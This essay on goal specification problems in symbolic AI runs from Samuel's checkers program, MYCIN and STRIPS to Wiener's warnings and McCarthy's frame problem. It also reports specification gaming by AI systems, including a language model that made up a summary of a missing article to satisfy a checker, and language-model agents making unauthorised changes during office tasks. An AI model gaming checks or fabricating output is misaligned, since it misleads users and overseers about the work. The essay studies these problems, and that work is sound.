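# Goal Specification Problems in Symbolic AI: What Was Recognised, What Was Tried and What Was Passed On

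## How symbolic AI systems were given goals, rules and scores

Symbolic AI programs work with logical sentences, rules, descriptions of actions and goals that people write in explicit symbols. This was the leading approach to artificial intelligence from the 1950s into the 1980s, and much planning software still uses it. Someone has to state a symbolic program's purpose in a form the program can use, because the program does not learn it from examples. That statement is the program's goal specification. Researchers noticed early that a program can meet its specification exactly and still produce a result nobody wanted. Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend and not merely what they stated or rewarded, deals with a similar gap today in systems that learn.

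The builders of symbolic systems specified a system's purpose in three main ways. They gave search programs a numerical score, expert systems a set of if-then rules, and planners a condition that had to be true at the end of the plan.

### Scores, rules and goal conditions

Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that chose moves by scoring positions. No computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. This is heuristic search, which explores possibilities using rules of thumb that often find a good answer quickly but don't guarantee one. The score was a sum of measured features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. The program then worked backwards to the present move, assuming that it would choose the highest score at each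 of its own turns and that the opponent would choose the lowest. Winning at checkers means leaving the opponent without a move, which usually happens far beyond the look-ahead. Samuel therefore used the advantage in pieces as a substitute for winning, with two kings worth three ordinary men.

An expert system gives advice in a narrow field using rules that its builders have drawn from specialists. A classic example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the project, describes its two main parts as a knowledge base, which held rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C", and an inference engine, which applied them. The engine mostly worked backwards. It started from a question, such as which organism was causing a patient's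 meningitis, found the rules whose conclusions were relevant, and tried to establish their conditions, asking the physician questions along the way. William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) reproduces one such rule. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, is taking corticosteroids, and there is only circumstantial evidence, the rule gives *E. coli* as a possible cause with a strength of 0.4 and *Klebsiella* with 0.2. The aim of curing the patient without doing harm was not written anywhere in MYCIN and was reflected only in the conclusions of its rules.

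A planner searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to one where the goal holds. The most influential way of posing such a problem comes from STRIPS, a program for a Stanford Research Institute robot that moved through rooms and pushed boxes. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described the robot's world as a list of logical sentences and wrote the goal as another. "Push a box to place b" became ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some object u is a box and is at b. The formula leaves out the pushing and specifies only the result, so a box that somebody else had left at b would satisfy it.

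Each action in STRIPS has preconditions that must hold before the robot can perform it, a delete list of the facts it makes untrue or at least uncertain, and an add list of the facts it makes true. The program leaves all facts not on these lists unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit statements of what each action did not change, such as that objects stay put when the robot moves. The difficulty of having to specify all this is called the frame problem.

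The 1970 note describes a small task in which object B has to end up at place k and object C must no longer be at place c. The program's plan is to go to c, push C to b, and from there push B to k. The goal does not specify where C should go, which is harmless when the objects are boxes in a laboratory. The search selects b, where B starts, because pushing C there brings the robot to the object it has to move next.

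Planning researchers now use a leaner version, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), set out as four items ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. F is a finite set of fluents, the properties of the world that actions can change. I is the set of fluents true at the start, A the set of actions, and G the set of fluents that must be true at the end. A state is simply the set of fluents that hold in it, and every fluent outside the set counts as false. The robot can perform an action a in state s if all its preconditions are in s, and the new state is

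(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

that is, s without the delete list and with the add list. A plan solves the problem if its final state contains every fluent in G. Whatever else the final state contains makes no difference. The written description of the fluents and the actions is the domain model.

### A robot clears a table

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table that has one stack of dishes on it. Six fluents are enough to describe the situation: *on-table*, *in-cupboard* and *on-floor* for where the dishes are, *whole* for their condition, *cupboard-open*, and *table-clear*. At the start, the dishes are whole and on the table, and the cupboard is shut, so the initial state is I = {on-table, whole}. The goal is G = {table-clear}. The robot has three actions.

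| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cupboard | none | cupboard-open | none |
| Put the dishes away | on-table, cupboard-open | in-cupboard, table-clear | on-table |
| Push the dishes off | on-table | on-floor, table-clear | on-table, whole |

One plan is to open the cupboard and put the dishes away. Opening the cupboard leads to {on-table, whole, cupboard-open}. Both preconditions for putting the dishes away now hold, and doing so leads to {whole, cupboard-open, in-cupboard, table-clear}. This set contains *table-clear*, so the plan is a solution.

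A shorter plan is a single push. Its one precondition holds from the start, and the result, {on-floor, table-clear}, also contains *table-clear*.

The two plans are equally correct under the definition. A planner that looks for the plan with the fewest actions will return the push every time, even though it has no bug.

### Where a specification can fail

In the table example as it stands, the fault lies in the goal, G, which omits *whole*, the fluent for the dishes being unbroken. The domain model includes this fluent, the push deletes it, and the planner correctly predicts broken crockery on the floor. Adding *whole* to G fixes the case, because no plan that includes the push can then succeed, but this protects only the dishes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes this point about a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. A designer who thinks of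 the vase can penalise breaking it, but there may be many other things the designer has not thought of.

The domain model can also leave something out. If its author never wrote a fluent for breakage, nobody can include breakage in the goal. Klassen and colleagues suspect that this is why planning researchers paid so little attention to incomplete goals. People built domains by hand for particular tasks, often "without the necessary symbols to even represent many side effects". It is worse if the author includes the fluent but forgets to put it on the push action's delete list. STRIPS assumes that whatever is not on an action's lists stays the same, so the planner predicts that the dishes will survive the fall. In the model, the push then satisfies even the improved goal {table-clear, whole}, and a better goal would not help because the prediction is wrong.

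Rules fail differently, because a rule can be sound and still leave out its reason or its limits. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason, which MYCIN did not record, is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The omission is harmless for most children, and Clancey observed that physicians often cannot explain the rules they follow, because the reasoning steps between condition and conclusion stay the same from case to case. It matters when the case is unusual. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the Stanford report of the same research, points out that an expert can break a rule in a non-standard situation because he can reason about its justification. A physician with a child in mortal danger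 and no other drug available can weigh stained teeth against the child's life, but the rule alone gives no basis for that comparison.

Rules can leave out their limits in the same way. Another MYCIN rule applies only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Clancey explained the age condition as a social assumption that people who are not adults do not drink heavily. The rule therefore excludes a sixteen-year-old who drinks heavily, and it does not indicate that the age condition is a guess about teenagers rather than a fact about disease.

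A program's score can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Samuel noted that reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term would make his program play "give-away" checkers, and that with learning it would only get better at giving pieces away. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. A wrong sign is easy to spot, but the trouble he had with endgames is more instructive. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so once the program had stored those positions with their winning scores, every available move looked equally good, including those that wasted time. The score showed that the game could be won but did not reflect progress towards winning it. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move ahead that a win lay, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one. Several of his early attempts at machine learning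 had failed because they lacked such a correction.

The table-clearing robot could go wrong in this way too. If its score depends on how few dishes its camera sees on the table, it could get full marks by throwing a cloth over them.

### Side effects and specification gaming

Alignment researchers have names for two of these results. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change a plan brings about that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The definition does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The cupboard plan has three side effects: the dishes have left the table, they are in the cupboard, and the cupboard is open. The floor plan also has three: the dishes have left the table, they are on the floor, and they are no longer whole. If the domain model left out *whole*, the floor plan would have only two side effects, one fewer than the cupboard plan, and would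 rank as the better plan by this count.

Later definitions therefore include a judgement about what the person wanted. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents (systems that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions), treats an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, nobody explicitly asked for it and a careful agent could have finished the job without it. Smashed dishes meet both conditions, but an open cupboard fails the second because the agent had to open it to do the job.

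*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists in advance, for each of 201 office tasks, which changes the user has authorised. Any other change an agent makes counts against it, even if the change is harmless. Across eleven language models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. The figure is this high largely because of ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting and where the test sets no goal condition that a run could fail. On clear requests it was 4.1%, but an ordinary check of the final result would have passed these runs.

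The other name is specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use it for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Putting the cloth over the dishes is also specification gaming. Whether the push to the floor counts depends on how one interprets the intended outcome, because it does clear the table.

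In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Every leading model they examined gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. In one setting, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file, and had information that the checker tested only whether each answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article. Symbolic AI also has possible cases of specification gaming. The best known is EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb.

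People who built or criticised these systems have explained their goal specification problems in five ways. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that machines would carry out a purpose before people could notice it was the wrong one. The logicists, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, thought the machines lacked a full account of what actions change. Builders of expert systems blamed how little their programs knew beyond their rules. Planning researchers blamed goals that stated only the condition to be achieved, and tried adding limits on what a plan may disturb, then preferences, utilities and questions to the user. Critics of symbolic AI held that no written goal can include the context its meaning depends on. These groups and later writers on their work disagree about whether symbolic systems really exploited their specifications, whether avoiding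 side effects is another form of the frame problem, whether common sense learned from data solves these problems, and whether any of the lessons reached today's alignment research.

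## Wiener's warning about purposes put into machines, and Samuel's denial

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked outside symbolic AI. His subject was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, but his main example was a symbolic program, the checkers player that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Wiener thought it showed that machines can escape their makers' control, which Samuel denied in print.

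### The argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a short article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He also rejected what people took this to mean, that a machine always remains subject to its makers, who can step in and change its policy at any time. Most of his argument is about this second idea.

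Wiener first argued that as people automate more of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions, designers and operators lose an "effective understanding" of the process. In game playing, for example, a simple program scores the features of the board with fixed weights, and an opponent soon learns how it plays. A learning program also goes back over past games and adjusts the weights to favour whatever went with winning. According to Wiener, checkers programs of this kind could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer chooses the list of features, but not the weights the program arrives at or the tactics that follow from them.

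Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but they may do so too late. A machine that is faster than people, even if it is no cleverer, can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, and by then criticism can't prevent anything. He compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver has reacted to what he sees.

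The next step in Wiener's argument comes from control engineering. People control things by feedback, which means that they act, observe the result and correct themselves. An operator who wants to prevent a disaster therefore needs a way to stop the machine and must know in time that it should stop. Wiener compared an operator who has a working off switch but no timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who can't stand up because no signals come back about the position of his limbs.

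Wiener therefore concluded that before people start a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere with effectively, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

Wiener's warning is conditional. A badly stated purpose is a nuisance that people can correct if they can watch the machine, understand it and halt it in time. The specification has to be right from the beginning only when they can't. For example, if a household robot plans to push the dishes off the table and shows its owner the plan first, she can refuse. If it acts without showing her, she learns what was wrong with the goal too late to save the dishes.

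Nuclear missiles were an obvious example in 1960 of a fast and irrevocable process. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a historian's account, connects Wiener's article with the change from nuclear bombers to missiles. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. The decision to fire missiles had to come within minutes, and nobody could call the missiles back after launch.

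### What goes wrong in Wiener's cases

Wiener illustrated the argument with a mixture of forecasts and old stories, and they don't all show the same fault.

Wiener's most serious case was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. It would have to train on a war game, with rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, Wiener expected the machine to produce a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* quotes this passage for its overlap with present-day writing on AI risk. Samuel's program also used a substitute for winning, an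 advantage in pieces, but Samuel could play real games to see whether the substitute worked, which is impossible with nuclear war.

In a more ordinary case, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The goal leaves out whether anyone wants the bottles, and the owner finds out too late that nobody does. Either prompt sales figures or a goal that counted only saleable bottles could have saved him from bankruptcy.

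Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate machines that run too fast for people to know when to turn them off. The story doesn't fit this very well, because the boy who has set a broom to carrying water can see the water rising but doesn't know the spell to stop it. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned while looking for it in his master's books. In terms of the medical comparison, he suffers from paralysis, not ataxia. The order he gave was also faulty. In the version of the tale that Wiener retold a few years later, the master wants his water butt filled, and the boy sets the broom to fetching water, an activity with no end. A planner with the goal "the butt is full" would at least have stopped once the butt was full.

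In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. The paw has granted the wish exactly, and the fault is that the wish set no limit on what else could happen. In planning terms, the son's death is a side effect. Feedback would not have helped, because the parents learn how the wish was granted only after it has come true. They then use a second wish to ask for their son back, and a ghost knocks at the door.

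Wiener's comparison with slavery raises a separate problem, which can arise even when nobody misstates an order. People want a slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help them, and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. Such a slave gets his way because he understands more than his master and has wishes of his own. Wiener concluded that as machines become more capable, the domination by machines that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen comes nearer.

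This argument is separate from the one about purposes, and weaker. The monkey's paw is dangerous because it does what someone asked, whereas the danger with the slave is that he may disobey. Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have wishes that compete with its owner's. He seems to have conflated the two dangers, since his list of tales about literal-minded magic also includes the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him, even though the fisherman hasn't asked for anything.

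### *God and Golem, Inc.* and the human critic

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the same stories and described their literal-mindedness more sharply. Magic grants what you literally ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend", and he expected automation to do the same. A machine playing a war game will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless its programmer explicitly includes survival in the definition of victory.

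Wiener explained why writing survival into the machine's purpose is harder than it looks. People usually get what they want in stages, comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something is wrong, so they only have to see a little way ahead. Someone who hands the whole process to a machine has to foresee all of its steps at the design stage. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when it headed for a tree.

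Wiener was also sceptical of "fail-safe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. A failing pump, for example, might empty itself instead of exploding. Such devices are useful against a recognised danger, but he thought they had very little value against one that nobody had recognised. Similarly, adding "the dishes are whole" to a robot's goal guards against broken dishes, but not against harms that nobody has thought of.

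The book also suggests that people may specify goals badly because it suits them. Wiener pointed out that nobody is an expert in atomic war, because none has been fought with both sides armed with atomic weapons. Estimates of the damage are therefore guesswork, and generals, missile manufacturers and self-declared patriots all have reasons to prefer low guesses. Such people will ask for the £200 without adding the condition that the son should survive. Wiener also described "gadget worshipers", who like to hand a decision to a machine because it looks objective and relieves them of responsibility. If he was right, better methods of writing goals would not be enough, since some of the people who write them would rather leave out the awkward conditions.

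In a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener went further than in either publication. He said that anyone who gives a computer a criterion for winning a war had better be sure it is what they really want and "not a formalization of what you want". Nobody could follow this advice literally, because a program of the time could use only a formal criterion. Unless the formalisation captured what people wanted, there was nothing to give the machine.

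*God and Golem, Inc.* offers a way around this problem, at least for some tasks. Wiener distinguished activities with a clear criterion of success, such as checkers, from those where people have to judge the result and their judgement is hard to reduce to rules, such as machine translation. As a partial test of translation, he proposed having one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back. If the translation is good, the text should still be recognisable, but a recognisable text doesn't prove that the translation is good. He saw no prospect of formal rules for deciding whether it was, so he wanted an expert human translator to act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, as a teacher does with pupils. While translating, the machine could also offer several versions of each sentence for the translator to choose from.

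Wiener thought the same applied even more strongly to medical diagnosis. In his view, a machine could help pick out the signs a doctor should consider, but one with a "closed, permanent policy" would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths. MYCIN's builders later gave their program a role close to the one he recommended, as an adviser to physicians.

A human critic can deal with the bottle factory and with bad translations, because somebody can judge the product before much depends on it. Using a critic gives up some of the speed that makes the machine attractive. Wiener accepted this, and expected a translation office to keep its linguist and get through more work. By his own account, a critic doesn't help in the nuclear case, because the critic has to be an expert and there are none. In the interview, he asked instead for a machine that would tell people what happens if they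 push the button under various circumstances and, above all, when not to push it.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener's article in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He added that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in its quotation of the sentence, so Samuel was clearly responding to Wiener.

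Samuel's main argument is that any intentions a machine appears to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who disagrees has to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

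This is a good reply to part of what Wiener had written. Samuel knew his checkers program better than anyone. If he had reversed the sign of one term in its score, it would have played to lose. It adjusted its weights because he had written a procedure for adjusting them, and if its play surprised him, he could trace the surprise back through rules he had chosen. The program had no wishes of its own that could conflict with his, as a slave's can with a master's, so Wiener's comparison with a slave gives no reason to fear a machine. Samuel's account also rightly leaves responsibility with people. On this view, an official who blames the computer for a disaster is blaming an instrument that he or his colleagues instructed.

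But Wiener's argument about purposes doesn't require the machine to have a will. When the table-clearing planner pushes the dishes onto the floor, it is carrying out what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, derived from the stated goal by rules its programmer wrote. The dishes break without any magic or malfunction. Wiener's war machine would arrive at sacrificing its own country in the same way. Literal-minded magic is dangerous because it grants only the stated wish and leaves out what the wisher took for granted, such as that a father would rather keep his son than have £200. On this point Samuel's description of machines supports Wiener's conclusion.

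Wiener and Samuel's disagreement depends on the meaning of "put in", which can refer to what the programmer wrote down or to everything that follows from it. Euclid's axioms contain his theorems in the second sense, but a person can write down the axioms without knowing the theorems. Samuel's claim is true in this second sense. The popular belief that Wiener attacked fails because it also assumes that the programmer foresaw everything that follows. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener agreed that "in one sense" the designer has built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but wrote that he need not have foreseen all its new habits. A designer who had foreseen them should have no difficulty beating the machine, yet Samuel's program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period.

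Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at checkers, and that after a little more instruction and practice he could defeat the program again. This helps Samuel's case slightly, because it shows a maker catching up with his machine. But to catch up, Samuel needed time and the chance to lose some games that didn't matter. The quoted passage is about where a machine's intentions come from. It does not address Wiener's claim that people may discover the consequences of their instructions only after the machine has acted.

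Wiener and Samuel hardly disagreed about who would be to blame. Asked in a 1964 interview about machines smarter than people, Wiener said that if man isn't the smarter of the two, the result will be suicide, not assassination by the machine. He added that machines would not declare war unless people set things up so that they would.

### Samuel's later verdict

Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, he looked back at the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), his comments on a paper of Wiener's from the early 1950s. He praised the paper as level-headed but said that Wiener had afterwards developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel said these fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener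 had not lived to see how much good computers did.

This judgement is hard to fault for the years up to 1981, since no machine had started a war and computers had plainly been useful. But it has little bearing on Wiener's argument, because his warning applied to machines that act faster than people can interfere, and most computers of the period did not. Wiener had written in 1964 that an inadequate view of human purposes had been fairly harmless in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on it, so he would have expected little harm while machines were weak.

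Samuel's other observations make his verdict look weaker. He attributed Wiener's early calm to a belief that computers would always be severely limited because they were so bulky compared with the brain. In Samuel's view, Wiener had mistaken difficult things for impossible ones, and hadn't foreseen the improvements in speed, cost and reliability, or chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. If so, Wiener had underestimated how soon machines would be able to do the things he worried about. He also didn't have to give up his belief about the limits of computers to issue his warning, since *God and Golem, Inc.* still describes a computer comparable to the brain as filling a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper.

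Samuel quoted a sentence from the early paper that might have settled much of the quarrel. In it, Wiener wrote that the danger from machines was not an independent will and purpose but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener thus denied machines a will as firmly as Samuel did, but still saw a danger in them.

### Minsky's afterword

In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of symbolic AI, gave a similar warning in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction story *True Names*. Most of the afterword is about how minds use symbols to control machinery they don't understand, but Minsky also predicted that programming as people knew it would end. Instead of spelling out procedures, people would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He looked forward to this, but he thought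 it brought some very serious risks.

Minsky shared Wiener's concern. He held that it is always dangerous to leave a servant much choice of means, whether or not the servant is a program. The wider the choice, the more people expose themselves to accidents, and they may realise only when it is too late to turn back that the servant has misinterpreted their goals. He cited two of the stories Wiener had used, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, and added Faust. The risk comes from the same freedom that makes a planner useful. A program given a goal but no procedure can find a method its user hadn't thought of, which may be excellent or dreadful.

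Minsky raised another risk, which goes deeper than Wiener's warning. People often say that they know what they want but can't quite express it. Minsky called this self-deception, because they are assuming that the mind contains a self with pure, unmixed wishes that are only difficult to express. "We simply aren't made that way", he wrote. Wiener had told people to make sure that the machine's purpose was the one they really desired. If Minsky is right, they may have no single purpose to check it against, and a perfect translation of their wishes into logic would still contain their conflicts.

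Minsky apparently had no settled view of which of these risks should come first. The published afterword begins with self-deception, whereas the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984) begins with the choice of means. Both versions end with what he called the ultimate risk, which is that people will design goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People will be tempted to do so partly for the power and partly to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would first ask to be told what they wanted most. The slightest accident of careless design could lead machines that powerful to place their goals ahead of ours.

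Minsky gave no technical account of how this would happen, and his examples all come from fiction. For example, he described the Mailman, the villain of Vinge's story, as a machine with "motives of its very own", but the story suggests that those motives came from its designers. The Mailman grew out of a program that a team at the US National Security Agency had written to protect computer systems, and that somebody had carelessly left running. By the time the heroes destroy it, the Mailman is taking over the whole network to protect it from everyone, including its owners. One of the heroes remarks that the Mailman was only doing what its designers had made it to do.

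## The logicists' view: the machine lacks a full account of what actions change

While Wiener was warning about machines whose workings people could no longer follow, John McCarthy was proposing a machine that would act only on what it could prove. He presented the proposed machine, the Advice Taker, at a symposium in 1958. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) turned the idea into the logicists' research programme. People would write the machine's knowledge and goal as sentences of formal logic, and the program would search for a strategy that provably achieves the goal.

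McCarthy and Hayes also mentioned that people might create artificial intelligence without understanding it, by simulating natural selection among computer programs. They thought this dangerous, because a program that was intelligent in a way its designer didn't understand "might get out of control". Wiener had a similar worry about programs that learn. People can at least read every sentence a reasoning program relies on, including its goal.

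The sentences have to be sufficient for a proof, however. McCarthy and Hayes distinguished two problems: representing the world so that the right answer follows from the facts, and finding that answer. Their paper is entirely about the first. To set the search aside, they imagined a "Missouri program" with the motto "Show me". An experimenter gives it a proof that it ought to do something, and it checks the steps and acts if they are correct. Even this program was hard to get to act, because although its goal was easy to write, nobody had a concise way to write down what each action changes and what it leaves alone.

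### The situation calculus and the frame problem

In McCarthy and Hayes's notation, the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one fully, so the program has only some facts about it. Each fluent is true or false in a given situation, and result(a, s) is the situation that follows when the agent performs action a in situation s.

For the table-clearing robot, opening the cupboard has one effect axiom, which holds for every s:

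cupboard-open(result(open, s))

Putting the dishes away has another:

on-table(s) ∧ cupboard-open(s) → table-clear(result(put-away, s))

Suppose the dishes are on the table in the initial situation s₀, and the robot considers opening the cupboard and then putting them away. It can prove that the cupboard will be open after the first step. It also has to prove that the dishes will still be on the table, and it can't, because no axiom rules out that opening a cupboard makes dishes move. Somebody has to add

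on-table(s) → on-table(result(open, s)).

This is a frame axiom, a statement that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. To prove that the dishes end up unbroken, the robot needs two more, one for each step of the plan.

McCarthy and Hayes met the difficulty when they tried to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. Their premises included facts about the telephone book, the telephone and the other person being at home, but these weren't enough to prove that the caller would still have the telephone after consulting the book. They added the necessary assumptions by hand and admitted that these were "quite ad hoc".

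They calculated that with m fluents and n actions, an author might have to write mn such conditions. A domain with 20 actions and 100 fluents could therefore need about 2,000. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their teaching slides on knowledge representation, put the number at roughly twice that, since true fluents have to stay true and false ones have to stay false. Counting one condition per action and fluent, the exact total is slightly below 2,000 because actions do change some fluents. If each of the 20 actions changes five fluents, there are 100 changes to describe and 1,900 cases in which nothing changes, and the frame problem is how to avoid writing out those 1,900.

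A robot that lacks a frame axiom stands still because it can't prove that its plan will work, whereas one with an entry missing from a STRIPS delete list acts on a false prediction. The remedies that logicists tried all let the program assume that most things stay the same, which gets the robot moving but brings back the risk of false predictions.

### Bridges, leaks and a spoon in a cup

Effect axioms are themselves hard to state completely. McCarthy and Hayes's telephone plan assumed that if a person is at home, anyone who dials the right number will get into conversation with them. They listed seven exceptions, including a page torn out of the phone book, a blind caller and a telephone system that is out of order. An author could add a condition to rule out each one, but people can always think of more. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem.

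McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrated the problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. AI researchers usually represented each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The task is then to get from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings.

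McCarthy asked what justifies reducing the English puzzle to those numbers. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, the paper's section on the puzzle, he imagined giving it to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. If McCarthy rules out bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, then that a sea monster might swallow it.

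The bridge and the leak pose different problems for anyone who gives a machine a goal. The bridge gets everyone across in a way the questioner didn't mean, so it resembles specification gaming. Only the leak, which makes the intended plan fail, is strictly an example of the qualification problem. McCarthy wanted one method to deal with both. He thought it would be cheating to state in the puzzle that the boat is sound and there is no other way across, because people don't need to be told.

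Actions also have indirect effects, and the ramification problem is how to account for these without listing them under every action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot taking a teacup from a cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon leaves the cupboard too. But a frame axiom that moving a cup leaves everything else where it was would imply that the spoon is still in the cupboard. A programmer could list the spoon's movement as an effect of moving the cup, but would then have to do the same for sugar, tea and anything else a cup can hold. A general law that whatever is in a container moves with it avoids this repetition, but the program then has to work out the law's consequences before it assumes that everything else has stayed put.

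### Assuming that nothing else changes

STRIPS dealt with the frame problem by assuming that anything not on an action's lists stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes had made a similar proposal in 1969, to attach fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by the fluents it changes, with all others presumed unchanged. A domain with 20 actions then needs 20 descriptions and no frame axioms.

This convention works well for moving boxes, but it is part of the program's procedure and the program can't reason about it. Vo and Foo (2011) point out in *Reasoning about Action* that STRIPS often can't express domains with general laws, simultaneous actions or observations made at different times. The teacup shows why general laws are awkward. A fixed list of what changes when the cup moves either includes the spoon or leaves it out, but the right choice depends on whether the spoon is in the cup.

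The logicists therefore wanted to put the assumption into logic. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic programming solution to the frame problem*, calls it the commonsense law of inertia, the default presumption that what people know about the world before an action still holds afterwards. Classical logic can't express such a default because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If it follows from a set of facts that the boat is usable, it still follows when somebody adds that the boat has a hole in it. Around 1980 researchers developed several nonmonotonic logics, in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions.

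McCarthy's was circumscription. It assumes that a predicate P applies only to the things it has to apply to, given the facts. If A(P) is the sentence that contains the facts, circumscribing P adds

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)),

where Φ can be any predicate. In words, if Φ fits all the facts about P, and everything that is Φ is also P, then P covers nothing beyond Φ. Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. The predicate "is A, B or C" fits them, so the program concludes that there are no other blocks. If somebody adds that D is a block, the narrower predicate no longer fits and the conclusion disappears.

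McCarthy applied this to the river with the rule that people can use a boat to cross unless something prevents it. If the facts don't imply a leak, missing oars or a monster, circumscription lets the program conclude that nothing prevents the crossing. It also rules out the bridge and the helicopter, because nothing in the puzzle or in common knowledge requires them to exist. This requires the logic to treat "things that may prevent the use of a boat" as objects it can refer to.

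McCarthy didn't think that such conclusions were certain. He wrote that circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but that someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat its result as a hypothesis. A cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan. He also rejected the alternative of giving bridges and sea monsters low probabilities, because people think of the normal case before such possibilities occur to them.

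Circumscription fills in some of what a task description omits, but only by ruling out things nobody has mentioned. It would not stop the table-clearing robot from pushing the dishes off, because that is on the robot's list of actions.

### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy's treatment of the frame problem used a predicate AB, for "abnormal". A single axiom replaced all the frame axioms:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

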